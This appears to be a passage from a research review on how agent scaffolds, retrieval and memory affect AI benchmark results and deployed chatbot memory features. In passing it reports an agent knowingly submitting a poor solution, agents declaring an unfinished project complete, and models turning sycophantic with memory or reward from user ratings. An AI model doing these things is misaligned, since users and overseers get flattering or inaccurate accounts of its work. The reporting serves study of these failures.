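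Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages measure how often a scaffold won, not by how much, so they don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. Noise could hide a modest advantage. METR concludes only that the products don't make a huge difference. Its earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either.

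METR checked whether the products needed more tokens. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. METR plotted what each agent would have scored with a smaller budget, counting every run that had not finished by then as a failure. If the curve flattens well before the limit, more tokens would probably not help. The curve for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly flattened, so METR tested that combination again with 32 million tokens. Its preliminary time horizon barely changed.

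Judging by the run logs, the products seem to have done worse because they were working alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, such as saving its changes with the version-control program git, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve the results moderately. It also used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may handle the Codex scaffold better. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the products perform when a programmer checks the work every few minutes, which is how people mostly use them.

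### ARC-AGI-3 with and without earlier reasoning

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another on the same set of games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

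The two scaffolds differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The "Standard harness" gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter harness" uses what ARC Prize calls provider-designed context-management features. For Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long, a step known as compaction.

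OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described in July what happens without these features. In the official scaffold, the older GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It kept its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest messages too. If the model took ten moves to work out that a blue tile opens a door, but its notes recorded only the moves, it might have to work this out again at the next door.

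Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown. The company has an interest in a scaffold that makes its models look good, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a larger effect.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost with Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost with Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
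|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The scaffold changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. Extra reasoning generally helped a lot with the Standard scaffold but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where every score was already close to 100. A model that loses its earlier conclusions probably spends much of its reasoning on reaching them again, which would also explain why the runs with better scores cost less.

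ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

Comparing models run with different scaffolds can exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol had used the Standard scaffold. When both use the Standard scaffold, Astra scores about 55 points higher. The other 37 points come from the change of scaffold.

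Later models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard scaffold. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it gives 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. If these second-hand figures are right, the gap for OpenAI's models fell from 37 to 30 points. That doesn't show the scaffold is becoming less useful, because once a model scores 100 per cent with the adapter, further improvement can only narrow the gap.

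### Why the results disagree

A large gap between two scaffolds may mean only that one of them was bad. METR compared products with the better of two competent alternatives and found no clear difference. Starace's ReAct lacked the search tool that the other scaffolds had, and ARC Prize's Standard scaffold removes reasoning that OpenAI's models normally keep. Unsuitable keyword-search settings had similarly held back GPT-5.4. However, Haiku's score differed by 20 points and Gemini's by 11 between scaffolds with equal tools, so a missing tool can't explain every gap.

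ChatGPT and Codex already retained reasoning and used compaction when Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Using the same features in the benchmark raised the score without giving users of those products anything new. A forecaster who looked only at the Standard scores would have underestimated the existing products, and one who switched to the adapter scores in September would have seen a jump that came partly from the change in measurement rather than from AI progress.

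The kind of task probably matters too. A coding agent's files record its work, so an agent that has lost part of its history can reread the code and rerun the tests. In an ARC game, the board shows where everything is now but not why an earlier idea failed. Better elicitation can still help on software tasks, though. Starace cites an earlier study by Pimpale and colleagues in which it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33 to 62 per cent.

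The ARC results are the best evidence that memory itself can be the bottleneck, because the two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can carry forward. METR's comparison changed the instructions, the tools and the use of helper agents together. Keeping the history in a log file also seems to work. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that logs every board and lets Claude Opus 5 search the log with grep and its own scripts. Strands Agents contrasts its score of 99.95 per cent with an official score of 30.16, but it apparently used the 25 public games, so the two scores are not comparable. The ability to run code may also have helped as much as the log.

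In both cases the scaffold helps the model remember but contains no strategy for a particular game. Hand-written strategies transfer badly. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the scaffold's designers knew but 0 on an unfamiliar one.

These results show how much an agent loses when it forgets its own reasoning halfway through one long task. The Standard scaffold's notes last for one game, and ARC Prize did not test whether an agent plays better after a month of other games, so the results don't show whether long-term memory lets an agent improve from one task to the next.

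Training could also make a model depend on its usual scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, so they have rarely met the conditions the Standard scaffold creates. This would help to explain why forgetting hurts their performance so much. But METR did not find that GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, or that Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, which is evidence against models generally doing best in their makers' scaffolds. Perhaps a model gets used to the form in which it sees its history more than to particular tools and instructions.

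Researchers could separate these explanations by running models from several companies in each other's scaffolds, with and without retained reasoning, on both games and software tasks. If training is the main reason, each model's performance should drop most when it leaves the conditions it was trained under. If memory is the main reason, performance should drop by a similar amount for every model on the games, and only a little on the software tasks.

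Even on ARC-AGI-3, where the scaffold mattered most, it did not make up for an older model. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with both settings turned on, while Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the partly secret set without them. The comparison probably favours Sol, because its official score was higher on the public games (13.3 per cent) than on the partly secret set (7.8 per cent).

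## Records across many models and years

Researchers can detect a growth effect only by measuring the lead of good scaffolds over plain ones at several dates and checking whether it increases. The existing records come from published papers, a leaderboard, government tests and a forecasting tournament. Some cover more than a year, but most don't measure retrieval and memory separately from the rest of the scaffold.

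### Estimates from published papers

Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated the compute-equivalent gain of additions to models from published results, without running new experiments. This gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model as much as the addition does. The researchers looked for papers in which a small model with an addition performed at least as well as a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's gives a rough estimate of the gain, often a lower bound.

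| Addition and test | What the papers compared | Gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO retrieval, Wikipedia articles | 172 million parameters with retrieval, 7.5 billion without | above 43 | up to 1.1 times |
| RETRO retrieval, web text | 425 million parameters with retrieval, 7.5 billion without | 17 | up to 1.1 times |
| WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser | Eight times as many training demonstrations, or 175 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | above 13 | unchanged |
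| LATS agent, short programming problems | GPT-3.5 with the agent, GPT-4 without | above 10 | about 80 times |

The first retrieval estimate is easy to rework. All the RETRO models trained on 420 billion tokens, at about six operations per parameter per token:

(6 × 7.5 billion × 420 billion) / (6 × 172 million × 420 billion) ≈ 43.6

Everything cancels except the two model sizes. These were the largest and smallest models in the comparison, so it could not have produced a higher figure, and the true gain could be larger. But RETRO's datastore held copies of these Wikipedia articles, so part of the gain came from copying. On web text the estimate is 8 or 17, depending on the pair of models compared. On two other sets of text, retrieval hardly helped.

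The WebGPT figure compares more training in how to browse with a bigger model, so it doesn't measure how much the browser itself helps.

LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, has a model try several next steps, rate them and explore the promising ones. Davidson and colleagues assume five options at each of up to eight levels and two calls to the model per option, which gives 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the compute per answer. Some of the gain may come from this extra compute rather than the agent's design. With AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generating a thousand times as many candidate programs improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would.

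A second LATS estimate shows how much these numbers can depend on the score gap between two models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, and Davidson and colleagues put the difference in their training compute at about tenfold. LATS beat the simpler ReAct agent by 39 points, so Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

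Poorly trained baselines can also inflate the estimates. Davidson and colleagues first found gains of about nine from step-by-step reasoning on several tests, using Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have. With another company's better-trained models, the estimates fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth result was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

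The estimates therefore suggest only that retrieval could help small models a lot when the datastore covered the test material. Fang and colleagues later trained models to measure this benefit and found multipliers between 2.9 and 7.2. Neither study tracked the best available retrieval system from year to year, so neither gives a rate of improvement.

### Eighteen models on one leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the accuracy and cost of agents on tests of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Most of the tests have their own specialist scaffold, but the leaderboard also runs models in a generalist scaffold, where they do everything by writing Python code.

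In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress. Most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens.

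Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 94 to 95 per cent counts nearly five times as much as going from 50 to 51 per cent, because the last few points are usually the hardest.
2. Fit a formula that predicts this number from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. Its adjusted R² is 0.519, which means that it explains about half of the variation, after a deduction for the number of variables.
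3. Add a constant for each model and see how much more the formula explains. Then take these out, add a constant for each scaffold instead, and compare.

The scaffold constants explained more than the model constants, but this comparison probably favours scaffolds. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their constants can fit each benchmark separately, while each model has the same constant on every benchmark. One number can't describe a model that is good at coding and bad at browsing. Expensive models also tend to be better, and the formula already includes price, so the price term accounts for some of what the model constants would otherwise explain.

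The result also depends on the sample. Adding a very old model such as GPT-2 would make the choice of model look far more important, and adding a scaffold without tools would do the same for the choice of scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues note that all their results are relative to one generalist scaffold.

They also found that changing the scaffold can change how models rank. On GAIA, only about 58 per cent of pairs of models kept their order from one scaffold to another (a Kendall correlation of 0.17), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order stayed much the same. Overall, about half of the scaffold changes helped models fairly uniformly, and the other half helped some models and hurt others. A developer who knows how much a scaffold helped the last model therefore can't count on the same gain with the next one.

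Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have improved. They expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but this is their personal view, not a finding.

### A lead that opened and closed

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), charts SWE-bench performance over time with two lines. One tracks the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop, and the other tracks the strongest agent, which combines the strongest model with the best scaffold that outside developers had built by each date.

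The best scaffolds' lead over the simple loop peaked in late 2024, when AISI describes it as "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". This could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the simple loop solved 40 per cent of the tasks, the best agent would have solved about 56 per cent on the first reading and almost 80 per cent on the second. The lead was large either way, and a new model in the simple loop didn't match the previous generation's best agent. In AISI's latest tests, on models released up to October 2025, the gap had begun to narrow.

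AISI offers three possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. The benchmark may be close to saturation, which would leave less room for a lead. Scaffold developers may need time to adapt to each new model, in which case the lead should grow again. Or scaffolds may really be adding less than they used to, as the absorption argument predicts.

METR found that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over simpler scaffolds. This gives some support to the last explanation, because scores on METR's tasks still had room to improve. But METR tested only two pairings of model and product, on tasks outside SWE-bench, so saturation and delay may still explain part of the convergence there.

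Convergence also makes progress look faster to a forecaster who tracks only the simple loop. Suppose the simple loop rises from 40 to 75 per cent while the best agent rises from 56 to 78. The forecaster records a gain of 35 points, but the best available agent has improved by only 22. In the earlier period, when the best agent's lead was growing, the same forecaster would have underestimated progress.

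### Nine months of progress in a forecasting tournament

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots predict real events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Outside developers enter bots with their own scaffolds. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news, give a model a short prompt and combine five forecasts. Each bot gets a peer score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the actual outcome relative to the other bots. The average score is zero.

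According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points per question more than a simple bot. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals about 5.5 to 12 months of progress.

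The five best bots out of more than a hundred probably had some luck, so a typical good scaffold may help less. In the following tournament, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the ten best bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, as large as the lead. The winning developers' bots also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others, so the nine months include the benefit of more computation.

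The figure doesn't measure the value of retrieval either, because the simple bots already searched the news. Metaculus cites a live test of another system, the AIA Forecaster, whose forecasting error (Brier score) was 3.6 times as high without search. But in Metaculus's own spring 2026 tournament, a bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the same model with a news service. Better use of past cases may help more. About a third of the winning developers in autumn 2025 had their bots look up similar resolved questions, and none of the other developers did.

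Metaculus (2026) gives the rank of its best in-house bot in each tournament and the score of a team of leading bots against a team of professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Rank of the best in-house bot | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st | −17.7 |
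| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd | −20.0 |
| Autumn 2025 | 10th | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | −1.25 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* takes the fall in rank of its in-house bots as a sign that scaffolds continue to improve. In autumn 2025 an in-house bot with agentic search came 10th, and the best one without it came 14th out of 134. In spring 2026 the best in-house bot without agentic search came 18th out of 173. The 14th and 18th places are both just inside the top 10.5 per cent, so bots without agentic search did not fall relative to the size of the field. The best in-house bot in spring ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey were using the newer GPT-5.4. Newer models could explain much of the outside developers' lead.

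In an older control, reported in Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (2025), a bot that kept the same GPT-4o model and prompt fell from 4th to 17th to 44th place over three tournaments. Its rivals must have improved, but they could change both their models and their scaffolds, so this comparison also can't separate the two effects.

The comparison with professionals gives contradictory results. At 0.9 points a month, better models alone should have gained about nine points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, if the two kinds of score are comparable. The bot team gained almost 19, which suggests that scaffolds made progress faster. But measured from the third quarter of 2024 to spring 2026, models alone should have gained about 17 points, and the bot team gained only ten. The early scores have margins of error of around ten points either way, so the result depends mostly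 on which tournament the comparison starts from.

Metaculus has changed its view of scaffolds. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Metaculus' conclusion after the first quarter of 2025 that the base model matters most and that scaffolds bring marginal gains. A year later, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reported that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. This could be true even if scaffolds had not improved, because 34 of the 39 developers in the survey were using a frontier model by autumn 2025, so differences between models could no longer explain much of the variation in scores.

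Metaculus also expects scaffolds to speed up improvement, because their gains add to those from better models. One measurement can't establish this, because a lead that stayed at nine months would raise performance without making it improve faster.

### What published evaluations leave out

Anyone who repeats Davidson and colleagues' survey with newer papers will have trouble finding out what the researchers tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score (150 for GPT-5).

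The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap between the models tested and the best available also grows by about four points a year, so a trend line through published papers would understate how fast the best models are improving.

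The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that give a date and whose models have an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Errors in the estimated dates may account for some of the difference, but researchers who report dates may also be quicker to test new models.

Papers often leave out the settings too. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text articles on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings independently reduced a model's performance to 95 per cent of its best, the combined result would be 63 per cent of its best (0.95⁹). They also tried a similar calculation with real scores from SWE-bench. In the scaffold step, the score falls to 53 per cent of its previous value, but the model also changes, from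 Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few public results differ only in the scaffold, so its contribution is hard to work out afterwards.

### Acceleration and its possible causes

Overall progress seems to have sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

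Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast, which looks like both a level effect and a growth effect. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

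Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models but can't tell how much each part of the new approach contributed, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. AISI measured scaffolds' largest lead on SWE-bench in late 2024, so scaffolds were improving at about that time too.

Progress on the mathematics index also accelerated, which is some evidence against retrieval or memory as the main cause. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it apart from general mathematical knowledge, and the solver doesn't have to remember earlier sessions. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models no outside tools and showed no acceleration, but this is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. WeirdML also allows only five attempts to submit working code, and only about a year of its data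 comes from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI had little chance of detecting a change.

METR's time horizon is closer to the work that agents do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers run each agent six times on more than a hundred software tasks and fit a curve of success against task length. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted the data best. Epoch AI's newer analysis finds that the horizon has since been doubling faster. AISI applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks and found that the horizon had doubled at least every eight months or so, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

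METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. Its trend therefore includes improvements in scaffolds, though METR's comparisons suggest that these make little difference. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Because of this limit, the record is now a poor guide to whether the acceleration has continued.

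Long-term memory can have almost no effect on this trend, because METR's tasks are self-contained and METR compares the agents with people with little prior knowledge of the project, such as new employees or freelancers.

None of these records isolates a growth effect of retrieval or memory. Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers track the gain from the best additions over time and compare its growth with the growth of training compute. Metaculus' measure in months would suit this well. If the lead of good scaffolds grew from nine months to 12 over a year, systems that use them would have made 15 months of ordinary progress in that year, which is 25 per cent faster than the ordinary rate. To attribute that speedup to memory, researchers would need to run the same scaffold with and without its memory store, on tasks where an agent can use what it learned from earlier tasks.

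## Reports from deployed products with memory

Most benchmarks start with an empty memory store, so evidence about months of use has to come from products. This evidence is usually weaker than experimental evidence, because companies choose what to publish and seldom report how the product performs without memory.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the model added to the list only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that builds memories from past chats without waiting for a request. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one after July.

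Claude's memory developed in a similar way. In September 2025 Anthropic described a memory summary that users could read and edit, and Syracuse University tells its staff and students that memory reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026. The older version rewrote its summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the newer one saves separate topics during the chat, so if a user mentions a changed deadline, Claude can use it in the next conversation. The chatbot has shared its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for computer tasks, since August 2026, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*.

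By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Someone who mentions a nut allergy on Monday may therefore get a recipe for almond cake on Tuesday, unless they have turned on a setting that lets Claude remember this information. Even with that setting on, Claude never saves some details, including government ID numbers and criminal history.

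Google's Gemini first drew on past chats in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google was extending the feature to free users in some countries and turning it on by default. Gemini can also use Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube history if a user connects them. In November 2026 Google added a summary of what Gemini remembers, officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the country (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

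In all three products, software makes most of the decisions about what to save and when to use it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when past information seems likely to help. ChatGPT may also add remembered details to a web search, such as a user's diet when she asks about restaurants. Claude can use retrieval to search old chats, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives the exact text that enters the context window, so an outsider can't reproduce a personalised conversation exactly.

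### Reading and deleting a memory

| Product | What a user can inspect | What can remain after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, any saved memories, and sources under some answers | A saved memory remains when the user deletes the chat it came from |
| Claude | Every saved topic, and links to past chats that Claude refers to | Saved topics remain when the user deletes the chat they came from |
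| Gemini | A summary and a history of changes to it | The original chat remains when the user deletes a line from the summary |

Removing a fact completely can take several steps. A ChatGPT user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but leaves the source in place. Google says users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app should delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. If they do only one, Gemini may find the fact again in the remaining source.

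In Claude's older memory, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary. Now, if a customer deletes the chat in which she gave her new address, the address can stay in memory as a separate topic. She can read and delete that topic if she knows it exists.

Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that turning off Gemini's memory stops it from learning new facts but doesn't erase the old ones. Even when a user deletes a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years if human reviewers have read it, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

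### Long coding projects

Memory has carried some coding projects through many context windows. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 that hands a project from one session to the next:

1. In the first session, the model writes a list of features the program needs, all marked as failing. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, the list had over 200 entries. The model also creates a start-up script and a progress file.
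2. Each later session begins with an empty context window. The model reads the progress file and the record of earlier code changes, then checks that the program still runs.
3. The model chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a web browser.
4. It marks the feature as passing, saves the code and writes down what it did.

Without this scaffold, the model often tried to build everything at once and filled its context window halfway through, so the next session had to guess what had happened. In other attempts, a later session found several working features and declared the project finished. Anthropic describes these failures and its remedies but gives no success rates with or without the scaffold.

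An earlier announcement from Anthropic, in September 2025, does include a measured gain from two features. Context editing removes old tool results from the context window, and the memory tool lets the model store notes in files outside it. On Anthropic's own test of agents that search for information, context editing alone improved performance by 29 per cent over the baseline, and both features together improved it by 39 per cent. If both figures use the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8 per cent over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Most of the gain therefore came from removing text. The test is internal, so nobody outside the company can check how typical its tasks are.

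Newer models have made part of these scaffolds unnecessary. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it seemed to be running out of context. The remedy was to start a fresh session with a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran dropped the fresh starts and let the software summarise one continuous session. Opus 4.6 also made it possible to stop dividing the work into short stages. The newer models clearly absorbed these procedures, but the code and the plan still had to be stored outside the model.

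In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported on a larger project, in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about 20,000 dollars. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and they used an extensive set of tests to find what was still broken. Even with the notes and tests, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before towards the end of the project.

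Carlini did not run the project without the notes, so his report can't show how much they contributed. The tests may have mattered more, since they accurately identified the program's faults in every session, whatever earlier sessions had written down. Memory let the agents keep working on one long project, and the compiler improved over 2,000 sessions, but there is no evidence that the agents got better at writing compilers.

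### Two Pokémon players

In February 2025 Anthropic began broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's adventure game that takes people around 25 hours or more. According to Anthropic, Claude won three of the eight badges needed to finish the game, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet, from a year earlier, had failed to leave the first house. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game.

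The results don't show that Gemini was the better player, because the two models had different scaffolds. Claude received screenshots, some data from the game, and notes that it could edit. Gemini's scaffold, by the independent engineer Joel Zhang, also built a text map of the places it had visited. Gemini could call on copies of itself with special instructions to find a route or solve a boulder puzzle. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the broadcasts as a benchmark, because the models had different tools and information.

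Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives times for two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, while Zhang was still changing the scaffold, and the second took about 406 hours with the finished version. The improvement may well be due to the scaffold, but two runs are too few to rule out luck.

The map is an example of memory replacing a skill. Claude had to work out from pictures and notes whether it had already tried a corridor, and it spent days in one cave, whereas Gemini could check the map. Giving both models the same map would show how much of Gemini's lead came from the model itself.

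### The same question from different users

Personal memory is meant to change a model's answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT lists types of equipment and leaves the user to check which ones fit. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a specific part. The second answer is more useful, but nobody could predict it from the question and the model alone.

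Whether a system recalls a preference can depend on how the user phrased it months earlier. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, reading the full history, recalled 99.3 per cent of the preferences that users had stated directly, but only 49.0 per cent of those that came up in passing during another task, such as correcting an email. Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini recalled 97.7 and 30.9 per cent. Two people with the same allergy could therefore get different advice because one stated it directly and the other only mentioned it while asking for help with something else.

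Memory can also make a model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without this material. Models generally agreed with the user more when they had it. The increase was largest when they received a condensed profile like those memory features produce, reaching 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

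Part of this effect does not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic, so a long exchange in the context window may be enough to make some models more agreeable. The models echoed a person's political or other views only when they could infer those views from the conversations.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the best-known case of sycophancy in a product mainly to a combination of changes in training, not to memory. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. The training changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says memory also made the flattery worse in some cases,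 but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's account also shows that ordinary tests can miss a change in behaviour. Benchmark results and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

### Repeated runs of the same agent

Agents' results vary even when their memory stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks. It measured whether repeated runs agree, whether small changes to the task alter the result, whether agents can predict when they are likely to fail, and how serious their failures are. Recent models were much more capable than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

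An average score can hide how often an agent fails over repeated attempts. If an agent completes a task in 90 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it completes eight in a row only about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A company that uses the agent for the same job every day will care about the 43 per cent at least as much as the 90.

This variation also makes it hard to tell whether memory caused a surprising answer. Suppose an assistant recommends different printers to two customers. Their stored preferences may have caused the difference, or the same customer might have received either answer on another try. To find out, a tester would have to ask the question several times with each memory store and check whether the answers differ more between stores than within them. Rabanser and colleagues did not compare memory stores in this way, so their results describe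 the baseline variation, to which memory adds more.

### Outdated, false and planted memories

In OpenAI's own demonstration of an outdated memory, a user asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight. The model relies on a stored memory that the user is in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends restaurants there. Its reasoning is otherwise sound. The user can spot this mistake immediately, but a wrong assumption about income or health might affect many answers and be harder to notice.

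A memory can also be wrong from the start. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reporter found his Gemini profile remarkably accurate overall, but it mixed up some of his real interests with subjects he had raised only to test the software. He could correct the entries by telling Gemini what was wrong. This is one person's experience, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

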